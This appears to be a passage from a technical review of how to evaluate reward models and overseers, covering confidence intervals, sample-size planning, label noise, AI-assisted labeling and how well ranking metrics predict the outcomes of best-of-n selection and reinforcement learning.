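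The bootstrap gives a confidence interval while keeping each pool together. The evaluator computes the metric for each of the 500 prompts, draws 500 prompts at random with replacement, and averages their scores. After repeating the draw and averaging 10,000 times, the evaluator takes the middle 95% of the averages as the 95% confidence interval. For recovery, the evaluator divides the total actual gain over the drawn prompts by the total possible gain, instead of averaging scores. To compare two overseers, the evaluator scores both on the same drawn prompts and records the difference each time.

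This interval accounts for the randomness in the model's responses and any randomness in the overseer's scores, because both vary from prompt to prompt. It doesn't account for bias in the gold labels or a mismatch between the test prompts and real use.

The evaluator should also draw related prompts together. RMGAP, for example, has four versions of each prompt with the same four responses, so those four versions form one item. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does the same with paraphrases of one question.

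Two formulas cover most planning:

prompts for a margin of ±m = (1.96 × spread / m)²

prompts to detect a difference of d = (2.80 × spread / d)²

The spread is a standard deviation across prompts. For a margin, use of the spread refers to one overseer's scores, and for a difference, to the per-prompt gaps between two overseers. The margin is for a 95% interval. The larger multiplier, 2.80, gives an 80% chance of a statistically significant result when the true difference is d. Using 1.96 instead would reduce that chance to about 50%.

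### Error bars for one overseer

When each prompt's score is either 0 or 1, the spread is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the accuracy. The spread is 0.458 at a top-1 accuracy of 70%, so a margin of ±5 points requires 323 prompts and a margin of ±2 points requires 2,017. The 500-prompt plan gives a margin of ±4.0 points. Precision at 4 usually needs fewer prompts because each prompt's score averages four labels. If its spread is 0.3, a margin of ±5 points requires 139 prompts.

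Published benchmarks can be imprecise by this measure. RewardBench 2 (Malik et al.) has only 160 questions on precise instructions, so a score of 40% on that subset has a margin of error of ±7.6 points. It lists results for 25 overseers, and 23 of them score within 7.6 points of 40% on the subset, so many of the differences between them could be due to chance.

The small subsets also limit the precision of the headline score. For Claude Opus 4's 76.5%, the margin of error is about ±2.2 points (treating the Ties score as a simple accuracy). The three smallest subsets hold 24% of the questions but contribute 84% of the variance, because the score weights all six subsets equally. The margin would shrink a lot with 500 more questions on precise instructions but barely with 500 more on safety.

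Both the usual formula and the bootstrap give intervals that are too narrow in small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails when an overseer gets every question right, because it gives an interval of zero width, from 100% to 100%, even if the test had only 20 questions.

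For pass/fail results, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. Each takes a line or two of code. For a score of 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 83.9% to 100%. For a score of 40% on 160 questions, it runs from 32.7% to 47.7%, almost the same as the usual formula gives. When questions come in related groups, the standard correction for grouping also fails in small tests, and a Bayesian model of the groups works better.

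Graded metrics such as NDCG don't have a Wilson interval. Shah and Li give a conservative interval that holds for any sample size if every prompt's score falls within a known range. For scores between 0 and 1, the margin is ±0.061 with 500 prompts and ±0.136 with 100. These margins are wide because the method uses no information about the scores except their range.

### Comparing two overseers on the same prompts

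Suppose one overseer's true top-1 accuracy is 70% and another's is 73%. An evaluator who tests them on separate random samples needs about 3,550 prompts for each, or 7,100 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Testing both overseers on the same prompts takes far fewer prompts, because a hard prompt lowers both scores and so cancels out of the difference. Suppose only the better overseer is right on 9% of prompts and only the other is right on 6%, so exactly one is right on 15%. The variance of the difference is 0.15 − 0.03², or 0.149, and the formula gives about 1,300 prompts. The result then depends on the around 195 prompts where exactly one overseer is right, which should split roughly 117 to 78. For pass/fail results, McNemar's test checks whether such a split is more uneven than chance would produce. For graded results, the evaluator can use a paired t-test or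 bootstrap the differences.

The reduction depends on how often the overseers disagree. If exactly one is right on 30% of prompts, the number of prompts needed rises to about 2,600. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared the two approaches on 40 pairs of language models from a public leaderboard. The paired calculation needed fewer questions for every pair, by a median factor of 2.15.

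Power calculators make it easy to underestimate the number of prompts needed. In one of Kotawala's examples, the accuracies are 65% and 60%, the correlation between the two sets of results is 0.3, and the correct sample size is 1,028 shared prompts. But a user who takes the per-group figure of 736 from G\*Power or R's pwr package and multiplies it by one minus the correlation gets 515, about half the correct number. The same thing happens whenever the two accuracies are close. Calculating the spread of the differences directly avoids the problem.

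Even very large tests can be too small to separate closely matched models. Kotawala examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 12,032 questions. Four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were too small for the test to detect reliably, and the number rose to six after accounting for the grouping of questions by subject.

Comparing many overseers also takes more prompts. Five overseers make ten pairs, and testing each pair at the usual 5% level makes at least one false positive much more likely. Dividing the 5% by ten to correct for this raises the number of prompts needed from 1,300 to about 2,200. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, applies a slightly less demanding correction to every pair, including those the user might not have planned to report. Checking the results after each batch and stopping at the first significant one also makes a false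 positive more likely, so the evaluator should fix the number of prompts in advance or use a test designed for repeated checks.

### Labeling only the prompts where the choices differ

To find out which of two overseers is better, an evaluator needs gold labels only on prompts where their choices differ, because both get the same score on every other prompt.

Suppose the choices differ on 30% of the 1,300 prompts, and exactly one choice is right on half of those. The evaluator labels the two chosen responses on each of the 390 prompts where the choices differ, which takes 780 labels instead of the 20,800 needed to label every response in pools of 16. The other 910 prompts stay in the average as zeros. Leaving them out would make a 3-point difference look like a 10-point difference.

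This works for any metric that depends only on the gold score of the chosen response, such as precision at 1 or average gold quality. Top-1 accuracy with graded labels requires knowing which response is best, so the 390 pools need full labels. To report each overseer's own score as well as the difference, the evaluator can label a random sample of the shared choices.

### Recovery when there is little to gain

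Recovery is a share of the headroom, the gain that perfect choice would give over random choice. When the headroom is small, dividing by it magnifies the sampling error:

prompts for a margin of ±m = (1.96 × spread / (m × headroom))²

The spread is the standard deviation, across prompts, of the overseer's gain minus the product of its recovery and that prompt's headroom. Suppose gold scores run from 0 to 1 and the spread is 0.2.

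| Headroom | Prompts for ±5 points of recovery |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 6,150 |
| 0.20 | 1,540 |
| 0.30 | 680 |

With a headroom of 0.10, a 5-point error in recovery is an error of 0.005 in the average gold score. In practice, the spread often shrinks along with the headroom, because both are smaller when responses are similar in quality. Landesberg's interval was about ±2.2 points with 5,000 prompts, so ±5 points would have taken about 970 prompts. By the same scaling, a pilot with 24 prompts would have a margin of about ±32 points.

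Two overseers tested on the same pools have the same headroom, so the evaluator can test the difference in gold quality without dividing by headroom. Small headroom still makes differences in recovery hard to detect. If the headroom is 0.10 and the per-prompt differences in gold quality have a standard deviation of 0.1, detecting a 5-point difference in recovery takes about 3,140 prompts.

When the headroom is very small, the choice of overseer may not matter much. With a headroom of 0.1, for example, overseers with 60% and 50% recovery would differ by only 0.01 in average gold score.

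### More prompts or more responses

The best-of-n estimate from a labeled pool averages the gold scores with unequal weights. We can measure how much averaging happens with the effective number of responses, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. In a pool of eight, it is 8 for n = 1, 5.6 for n = 2, 2.8 for n = 4 and 1 for n = 8. As n approaches the pool size, the estimate for each prompt depends increasingly on a single response, so one lucky or unlucky choice can change it substantially.

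Larger pools fix this, but they use up labels that could have gone to new prompts. Suppose the evaluator can collect 8,000 labels and wants to estimate how often best-of-16 gives a passing response. The true rate is 70%, and two-thirds of the variance comes from differences between prompts and the rest from chance within each pool. If the responses near the top of the ranking are about equally good on average, the three ways of dividing the labels compare as follows.

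| Design | Effective responses per prompt | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 500 prompts × 16 responses | 1.0 | ±4.0 points |
| 250 prompts × 32 responses | 3.0 | ±5.0 points |
| 125 prompts × 64 responses | 6.8 | ±6.8 points |

Using more prompts gives a smaller error here, even though each pool of 16 responses gives only one choice. Moving from 500 pools of 16 to 250 pools of 32 would reduce the error only if differences between prompts made up less than about a quarter of the variance.

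When comparing two overseers, noise from the responses drawn for each prompt is more likely to exceed noise from the choice of prompts, because much of the difference between prompts cancels. In paired comparisons of language models, Wang (2025), *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that the noise from a model giving different answers to the same question was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging several answers made the comparisons much more sensitive. Whether this holds for overseers depends on the response pools. A pilot can test it by drawing two separate pools for each of 50 prompts and measuring how much the results for the same prompt vary.

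Wen and colleagues found that extra responses usually helped more than extra prompts. Their finding is consistent with the calculation here, because they measured how well a test predicted the results of optimization, while the calculation covers only sampling error. Larger pools of responses also take little extra work when software assigns the gold labels, and the evaluator needs them anyway if n is above 16.

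### What search research found about NDCG

For decades, search researchers have studied how many queries a test needs, and a query plays the same role as a prompt. Buckley and Voorhees (2000), in *Evaluating Evaluation Measure Stability*, supported the rule of thumb that a good experiment needs at least 25 queries and preferably 50. But they also found that precision at 30 had about twice the error rate of average precision, which uses the positions of all the relevant documents. They advised anyone using precision at 10 to test many more than 50 queries or to trust only very large differences. Voorhees and Buckley (2002), in *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, measured how often a different set of queries would reverse a conclusion, and found higher error rates than they had expected.

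*Topic set size design* (Sakai, 2015) provides the most useful figures for planning. It estimates the spread of several metrics from past competitions. The table shows how many queries are needed to detect a difference between two search systems with 80% power, using the top ten results.

| Metric and task | Difference of 0.05 | Difference of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| NDCG, web search | 279 | 72 |
| NDCG, news search | 460 | 117 |
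| Expected reciprocal rank, web search | 544 | 138 |

Expected reciprocal rank gives very little credit to good documents ranked below another good one. Its score therefore depends on only a few documents, and in web search it needs almost twice as many queries as NDCG. Top-1 accuracy and best-of-n at large n also depend on only a few responses, so they too tend to need more prompts.

Sakai's figures are deliberately cautious, because they leave out the reduction in queries needed when both systems are tested on the same ones. But differences of 0.05 and 0.10 may be too coarse for comparing overseers. In the pool of eight, a random ranking scores 0.804, so a difference of 0.10 is about half the distance from random to perfect. The gap between overseers A and B is only 0.053. An evaluator needs about 200 prompts to detect a difference of 0.02 when the paired differences have a standard deviation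 of 0.1.

Other studies of search have recommended between 25 and several hundred queries. The review in *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020) explains that the number needed depends on how similar the systems are. A pilot with 50 prompts is therefore a better guide than any general rule. The pilot will give only a rough estimate of the spread, so it makes sense to round the number of prompts up.

Sakai also compared labeling many documents per query with labeling few. For average precision on news search, 76 queries with an average of 731 labeled documents each were as reliable as 101 queries with 96 each. The second design needed only 9,696 labels instead of 55,556, or 17.5% as many, but its labels are harder to reuse, as with the earlier plan that labels only each overseer's top four responses.

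### Errors in the gold labels

Even random mistakes in the gold labels make overseers harder to tell apart. Suppose a fraction e of pass/fail labels flip at random. A response that should pass is labeled a pass with probability 1 − e, and one that should fail is labeled a pass with probability e. The expected difference between two overseers' scores is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2e. If the spread of the differences across prompts stays about the same, detecting the smaller difference takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many prompts.

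| Labels flipped | Share of the difference that remains | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 1.23 times as many |
| 10% | 80% | 1.56 times as many |
| 20% | 60% | 2.78 times as many |

With 10% of labels flipped, a true difference of 3 points looks like 2.4 points, and the number of shared prompts needed in the earlier example rises from 1,300 to about 2,040. An overseer whose choices really pass 70% of the time appears to score 66%. If the evaluator knows the fraction of labels flipped, e, the true rate is (observed rate − e) / (1 − 2e), but this correction also multiplies the width of the interval by 1 / (1 − 2e).

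Asking three raters to label each response and taking the majority reduces an error rate of 10% to 2.8%. The test then needs only 1.12 times as many prompts as it would with perfect labels, but 3.37 times as many labels, because each response is labeled three times. Collecting one label per response on 1.56 times as many prompts takes less than half as many labels. The evaluator should still have two raters label a few hundred of the same responses, because that is the only way to estimate the error rate e. Majority labels make more sense when prompts are scarce or when a wrong label could cause harm.

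All of this assumes that the gold judge is equally likely to mislabel either overseer's choices, which isn't true if the judge shares a bias with one of the overseers.

### Combining AI labels with gold labels

An AI judge can label thousands of responses at little cost, but its average may be wrong. Prediction-powered inference corrects that average with a small set of gold labels. For example, suppose an AI judge labels an overseer's choices on 2,000 prompts and passes 74% of them. On another 200 prompts, which experts also label, the judge passes 75% of the choices and the experts pass 70%. The judge is 5 points too lenient there, so the corrected estimate is 69%.

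The estimate is right on average however bad the AI judge is, but the gain in precision depends on the judge. If the AI judge and the experts agree on 85% of the choices in this example, the margin is ±5.7 points, compared with ±6.4 from the 200 gold labels alone. Giving the AI labels about 60% of their full weight, the best weight here, narrows the margin to ±5.1, roughly what 310 gold labels alone would give.

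Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved a limit on this kind of saving in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. If ρ is the correlation between the AI labels and the gold labels, adding any number of AI labels to n gold labels gives an estimate no more precise than n/(1 − ρ²) gold labels would give alone. In the example, ρ is 0.63, so the limit is equivalent to having 1.66 times as many gold labels. A correlation of 0.9 would raise it to 5.3 times.

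They also proved that the limit is at most 2 when the AI judge agrees with the gold labels no more often than the evaluated system succeeds (if both rates are at least 50%). For an overseer whose choices pass 90% of the time, an AI judge with 85% agreement therefore can't halve the number of gold labels. This is because failures are rare in this case, and the judge's mistakes are at least as common as the failures it is supposed to find.

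In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, using an AI judge rarely cut the number of gold labels needed by more than half, and did so only when one of the strongest models judged much weaker ones. Their theorem assumes pass/fail scores, a method that treats the AI judge as a black box, and gold labels on a random sample. An evaluator who chooses which responses to label could do better, but most of these methods aren't valid when earlier results influence what gets labeled next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to labels chosen this way, for ranking language models.

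Precision at k needs an extra step because people label single responses, while the metric describes a whole prompt. *PRECISE* (2026) considers every pattern of passes and failures among the top k, which is only 16 patterns for k = 4. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, tested the method on shopping searches. Adding labels from Claude 3 Sonnet to 30 human annotations reduced the standard error of precision at 4 from 4.45 points to 3.50. Matching that with human annotations alone would have taken about 48 of them, or 1.6 times as many.

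### One gold label per prompt

Product logs often contain one response per prompt and a rating from the user who saw it. Schweisthal and colleagues show how to estimate best-of-n quality from such data with a doubly robust estimator, which combines predictions with a correction. For each prompt, the estimator needs the logged response, its gold label, and at least n − 1 more unlabeled responses.

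For each prompt, the method first predicts the quality of every response in the pool, for example with an AI judge, and averages the predictions with the best-of-n weights. It then corrects this average using the one response that has a gold label:

correction = weight × (gold label − predicted quality)

The weight is approximately the best-of-n weight, n × u^(n−1), where u is the fraction of other responses that the overseer scores below the labeled one. If n is 4 and u is 0.9, the weight is 4 × 0.9³, or 2.92. If the predicted quality is 0.6 and the gold label is 1, the correction is then +1.17. A response at the 30th percentile gets a weight of only 0.11, because best-of-4 would rarely choose it. The estimate for one prompt can be far outside the range of possible scores, but the average over prompts is right even if the predictions are poor.

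In a simulation with a flawed overseer and inaccurate predictions, the 95% intervals for n = 8 were 0.052 wide, compared with 0.097 for a method that used only the weighted labels. Both methods' intervals contained the true value about 94% of the time. Intervals based on the predictions alone were 0.003 wide and never contained it.

At n = 256, the doubly robust intervals were almost nine times as wide, at 0.455. Half the best-of-256 weight falls on the top 0.27% of responses, so if each of 1,000 prompts has one randomly chosen label, only about three labels come from that part of the ranking. The predictions can still narrow the intervals a great deal. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, using only the weighted labels gave intervals 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide as the doubly robust ones at n = 256.

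The method suits a developer who already has the logs. Anyone paying for new labels should usually label the responses the overseer chooses, because those labels directly measure best-of-n quality and a few hundred give a margin of error of ±5 points at any n.

Schweisthal and colleagues also use their intervals to choose n safely. They pick the n whose improvement over a single response has the highest lower bound, and keep n = 1 if no lower bound is above zero. The bounds account for the developer having tried several values of n on the same data.

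### Choosing cases where overseers disagree

Gold labels are most useful for comparing two overseers when the overseers disagree, so some methods look for the strongest disagreements. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared ten reward models this way in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*. They generated five responses to each of 1,000 prompts and put the reward models' scores on a common scale. For each of the 45 pairs of reward models, they selected the ten pairs of responses on which the two models differed most. Claude Sonnet 4 served as the gold judge for the resulting 450 cases. The number of labels doesn't grow with the number of prompts, so the search can cover a very large collection.

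The results differed greatly from those of ordinary benchmarks. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 84.1% on RewardBench 2, came last and agreed with the gold judge on only 24.9% of its contested cases. An older Skywork model came first with 91.6%.

These percentages describe only the contested cases. A reward model that makes a few extreme errors can come last on these cases and still choose well on ordinary prompts. The selection of cases also depends on how the researchers rescaled the scores, since one outlying score can compress all the others. And with a single AI model as the gold judge, a shared bias could decide many of the cases. Luo and colleagues' method is good for finding an overseer's worst mistakes, which matter most when n is large or training is strong, but it can't estimate how often a product's users would get a better answer.

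To compare overseers fairly, an evaluator can draw a random sample of prompts and label every one on which the overseers' choices differ. The evaluator can also label strong disagreements more often than weak ones and still get an unbiased estimate, as long as each prompt has a known chance of selection and the evaluator divides its result by that chance. For example, a prompt with a one-in-five chance of selection counts five times.

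### Sample sizes by metric and goal

Unless noted otherwise, the table assumes pools of 16 responses and accurate gold labels. Detecting a difference means having an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level.

| Goal | Assumptions | Prompts | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy, ±5 points | Accuracy near 70%, one right response per pool | 323 | 323 |
| Top-1 accuracy, ±2 points | Same | 2,017 | 2,017 |
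| Precision at 4, ±5 points | Spread of 0.3 | 139 | 556 |
| 3-point difference in top-1 accuracy, separate prompts | 70% and 73%, one right response per pool | 7,100 in total | 7,100 |
| 3-point difference, shared prompts | Exactly one overseer right on 15%, choices differ on 30% | 1,300 | 780 |
| The same with 10% of labels flipped | Same | 2,040 | 1,220 |
| Recovery, ±5 points | Headroom of 0.10, spread of 0.2 | 6,150 | 98,400 |
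| Recovery, ±5 points | Headroom of 0.30, spread of 0.2 | 680 | 10,900 |
| NDCG difference of 0.05 | Spread as in Sakai's web search data | 279 | 4,460 |
| NDCG difference of 0.02, shared prompts | Paired spread of 0.1 | 200 | 3,200 |

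## Whether the metrics predict the results of selection and training

A precise score is useful only if overseers with higher scores produce better results. To check this, researchers score several overseers, use each one for selection or training, have a gold judge grade the outcomes, and calculate how closely the scores correlate with the grades. The sample size is the number of overseers, not the number of prompts. Each additional overseer can require another full training run, so most studies compare only a few.

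| Study | Overseers compared | Use | Source of gold grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-1,280 and reinforcement learning | Another reward model |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Training on preference pairs | Chatbot Arena users |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Standard benchmarks |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | Reinforcement learning | Standard benchmarks |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5 sets of rubrics | Reinforcement learning | GPT-4.1 and expert-written rubrics |
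| Shum and colleagues | 2 in the main comparison | Reinforcement learning | Software tests |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Reinforcement learning of four models | Another reward model |

### Predicting best-of-n results

In the largest and most encouraging test, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, on seven benchmarks that include mathematics, coding, factual questions and instruction-following. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the average results of their choices. The factuality subset was the best single predictor. The mathematics subset predicted results well in both mathematics and coding. The Focus and Ties subsets predicted results less well, probably because none of the seven benchmarks tests those skills directly.

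A strong correlation is unsurprising, since RewardBench 2 mostly measures best-of-4 accuracy and the outcome was best-of-16 quality. But the prompts and pool sizes differed, so the result does show that top-1 accuracy on one set of pools carries over to others. The reward models' scores also covered a wide range, so a benchmark could achieve a high correlation by separating poor models from good ones, even if it put the best five in the wrong order.

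Wen and colleagues found a weaker relationship in their artificial setting. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model served as the gold judge with the other nine as overseers, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, they measured the gain in gold score from optimizing against the overseer as a share of the gain from optimizing against the gold judge. Pairwise accuracy had a rank correlation with this share of 0.75 for best-of-1,280 and 0.61 for reinforcement learning.

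Overseers with similar accuracy could still produce quite different results. If an overseer's errors were independent of quality and both were normally distributed, pairwise accuracy alone would determine how much of the gain in the overseer's score was real. The real share would be half at 75% accuracy and about 90% at 90% accuracy. Many pairings of overseer and gold judge roughly followed this pattern, but some were far from it. Gold quality hardly fell as n grew with one gold judge, but with another it fell for nearly every overseer, including some about as accurate as overseers paired with the first judge.

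### NDCG compared with other metrics

The same experiment is the only one that directly compares NDCG with other metrics as a predictor. Wen and colleagues used five responses per prompt and computed every metric on the same responses. For NDCG, they used a response's position in the gold ranking as its gain, from 0 for the worst to 4 for the best. The table shows each metric's rank correlation with the outcomes.

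| Metric | Best-of-1,280 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy, two responses per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Pairwise accuracy, five responses | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| NDCG | 0.655 | 0.658 |
| Recovery in best-of-5 selection | 0.666 | 0.670 |
| Reciprocal rank of the first choice | 0.650 | 0.675 |
| Kendall rank correlation | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| Chatterjee's ξ correlation | 0.677 | 0.688 |
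| Calibration error | 0.173 | 0.063 |

Reciprocal rank is 1 if the overseer's first choice is the gold judge's best response, 1/2 if it is the second best, and so on. Calibration error, which measures how far the overseer's implied confidence in each pair is from its actual accuracy, was nearly useless as a predictor. The other metrics using five responses had such similar correlations that the differences could easily come from the choice of test responses. Correlations for NDCG, for instance, varied by 0.03 to 0.04 between samples of responses.

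The choice of metric may still matter despite this near-tie. The ten reward models differed only in how many random label errors they had learned from, so one that was worse at the top of the ranking was probably worse elsewhere too. Metrics with different weights can disagree only about overseers whose errors are in different parts of the ranking, like A and B from the first section. The weights also can't differ much in pools of five.

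### Training on preference pairs

In 2024, Frick and colleagues tested their PPE benchmark against the judgments of real users. They used each of nine well-known reward models to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The original Llama model generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the reward model's top-ranked response became the preferred response, and one from a random position in its ranking became the rejected response. They then trained each copy with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones and doesn't sample new responses during training.

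Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users compared the nine trained models and three untrained ones without knowing which was which. Their 12,190 votes gave the best trained model an Elo rating of 1216 and the worst 1172. A gap of that size means that users would prefer the best model's answer about 56% of the time. The starting model was rated 1178, so four of the nine reward models had produced no measurable improvement. (Each rating had a margin of error of about 10 points.)

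Pairwise accuracy on a separate set of human votes was the best predictor of these ratings. Frick and colleagues also tested the reward models on questions with checkable answers, where they compared pairwise accuracy with four other measures. One was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. The other three were the highest value of a best-of-n curve up to n = 32, its final value, and its squared error from the perfect curve. AUC and pairwise accuracy predicted the ratings better than any of the other three.

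They attribute this to DPO being off-policy, meaning it learns from responses collected in advance. A best-of-n curve shows whether a reward model's flaws appear when selection is strong, but a model trained with DPO gets no reward for discovering new responses that exploit those flaws. They suggest that best-of-n summaries may be more useful for training methods with a greater risk of over-optimization.

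This can't be the whole explanation, because the preferred response in every training pair was the reward model's best-of-16 choice. A reward model that chose badly would have supplied bad examples directly. However, the rejected responses came from all over the ranking, so errors further down also affected the training data, and metrics that cover the whole ranking would reflect those errors.

Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's pairwise accuracy on its weaker types of prompt predicted the ratings better than its average accuracy across types did, with a correlation that peaked at 0.80. The types included mathematics, coding and hard questions. They suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one area. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), a review of the field, cites this kind of result as a reason to design leaderboards that reveal shortcomings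 instead of averaging over them.

### Predicting the results of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is harder to predict than best-of-n selection. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models and averaged each trained model's results over nine benchmarks. The starting model averaged 54.1, and Tulu 3 8B DPO, an existing version trained with DPO on the same preference data, averaged 60.3. Reward models with low RewardBench 2 scores tended to produce worse models. But reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5, the highest score among those suited to this language model, all produced models about as good as the DPO version.

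The team reported the best checkpoint from each reward model's training runs. This is reasonable for a developer who can test checkpoints and stop at the right time, but it hides any later decline. Two reward models could reach the same peak even if performance with one of them fell soon afterward.

Some reward models with top benchmark scores did badly when used for training. Performance fell sharply when the reward model's base model came from a different line of development than the language model being trained. For example, reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct worked poorly for training Tulu 3 8B SFT, although both descend from the same Llama base model. Performance also fell, though less, when the reward model had learned from a different collection of prompts than the training run used. Changing the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't restore the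 lost performance. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of using the published reward model.

The strength of that penalty can also affect how predictable the results are. In one set of runs by Wen and colleagues, pairwise accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the results when there was no penalty and 0.67 with a moderate one. A stronger penalty lowered the correlation slightly. They attribute the improvement to the penalty keeping the trained model close to its starting point, where the overseer's measured accuracy still applies. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results in mathematics, but only 0.15 with mathematics results after reinforcement learning, probably because training on one kind of prompt affects performance on the others.

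### Equal at selection, unequal in training

Shum and colleagues give the clearest example of a best-of-n test failing to predict a training result. Two of their reward models for programming agents added 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points to the share of software issues solved when used to choose among several attempts. As rewards for reinforcement learning, the first produced steady improvement, but training with the second was unstable and eventually collapsed.

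The first reward model had an AUC 0.095 higher than the second, and its calibration error was about a third as large. A well-calibrated model's scores work as probabilities, so about 70% of the attempts it scores at 0.7 are correct. The second reward model gave some correct attempts very low scores and some incorrect ones high scores. In another comparison, the team trained an agent with a third reward model that was similar at selection but had a low AUC and poor calibration. That agent solved 12.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Live, a test of recent software issues, while an agent trained with the team's final reward model solved 20.4%.

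Shum and colleagues attribute the results to how reinforcement learning uses scores. A best-of-n test records only whether the top attempt is correct, but each training update uses the scores of all the attempts. Every incorrect attempt that outscores a correct one pushes the update in the wrong direction, and AUC measures how often that happens.

The argument about AUC is plausible, but the measurement is less clear because the team pooled 16,000 attempts at 500 tasks to calculate it. The pooled AUC partly measures whether a reward model can tell easy tasks from hard ones, which doesn't help in their training method because it compares attempts at the same task. Averaging the AUCs of individual tasks would have matched the training method better.

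The argument about calibration is weaker. The paper claims that training with calibrated scores is, on average, equivalent to training with the true labels. But an overseer that gives every attempt a score equal to the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated and provides no training signal. Wen and colleagues also found that calibration predicted almost nothing, although they measured it on pairs. Calibration could still be a useful warning sign, since the same shortcomings in training data may damage both calibration and ranking. The second reward model learned from a single source of tasks and from attempts by a different agent, while the first learned from a mixture of sources and agents. The two models differ in too many ways for the experiment to establish which difference caused the collapse.

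### Accurate scores that are too close together

A reward model can also rank responses perfectly and still train a language model very slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces this to low reward variance, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the language model's own responses to one prompt. This variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly drawn responses.

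Reinforcement learning raises or lowers a response's probability according to how far its score is from the average. If nearly all of the model's usual responses score between 0.50 and 0.52, every adjustment is tiny. The reward model may give 0.90 to an excellent response, but this hardly matters if the language model almost never writes one. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to improve quality by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the variance in these responses' scores. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time by a factor of 10.

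They also proved, for a simplified language model, that a perfectly accurate reward model can improve true quality far more slowly than one that gets almost every pair wrong. This is possible because the inaccurate model can still score a very good response well above the rest. The theorem shows only that such cases exist, not that accuracy is unimportant in general. In experiments with language models of up to eight billion parameters, reward variance and accuracy both affected the speed of improvement. Training with some reward models improved a language model more than training with the gold reward did, because their scores were further apart.

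Metrics based only on the order of responses can't detect this problem, as the earlier example from Bailleux and colleagues showed for NDCG. Developers often multiply all the scores by a constant to increase the variance. But using one constant for the whole dataset doesn't help much if the scores vary widely between prompts and very little between responses to the same prompt, as they did for the GPT-5 judge in Landesberg's study.

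Reward variance depends on the language model as well as the reward model. A reward model that separates excellent responses from good ones but gives all mediocre responses about the same score could train a strong model quickly and a weak one slowly. This might partly explain why a reward model's family mattered in the RewardBench 2 experiments, although Malik and colleagues didn't test this.

### Forgiving errors that do no harm

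If some scoring errors don't affect training, a metric that ignores them should predict results better. Shang and colleagues tried this in April 2026, using the analysis of scoring errors described in the first section. In their simplified model, the rate at which training raises a response's logit (the number that determines its probability) is:

growth rate = current probability × (score − average score)

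Suppose a language model writes an excellent response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and a bad one otherwise, with true values of 1, 0.8 and −1 respectively. If the overseer scores them accurately, the average score is −0.44. The mediocre response's logit then grows at a rate of 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372, about 26 times as fast as the excellent response's, which grows at 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.0144. As the mediocre response becomes more common, the average score approaches 0.8, which leaves the excellent response with little advantage. If the overseer wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, only the excellent response scores above average, and training moves directly towards it.

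Shang and colleagues use this reasoning to sort errors into three groups.

| Group | Error | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A bad response outscores the best one | The model can learn to produce the bad response |
| Harmful | A common bad response gets a middling score | Training can stall around that response |
| Benign | A response that isn't among the best gets the wrong score, but still one below average | It tends not to gain probability |
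| Benign | A response the model almost never writes gets the wrong score | It has little influence on the updates |
| Beneficial | A common mediocre response gets a low score | Training can reach the best response sooner |

Which group an error belongs to depends on the language model. An error that is harmless for one model can harm another that produces the misjudged response more often. A benign error can also become harmful later in training if the model starts to produce that response more often.

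Shang and colleagues turned this into a metric by changing the rule for counting errors. Ordinary accuracy counts an error whenever a rejected response outscores the preferred one. Their harm-aware accuracy counts it only if the rejected response also scores at least as high as the average score of the language model's own responses. For example, if the preferred response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 3, harm-aware accuracy counts an error if the model's average is 1, but not if it is 4.

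They then trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, repeating every run three times. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement in gold score better than ordinary accuracy. It also tended to reduce regret. Regret is the share of the best possible improvement that a developer loses by picking the reward model with the highest accuracy. If the best reward model would have raised the gold score by 0.5 and the chosen one raises it by 0.4, the regret is 20%. Giving less weight to errors on unlikely responses didn't help consistently.

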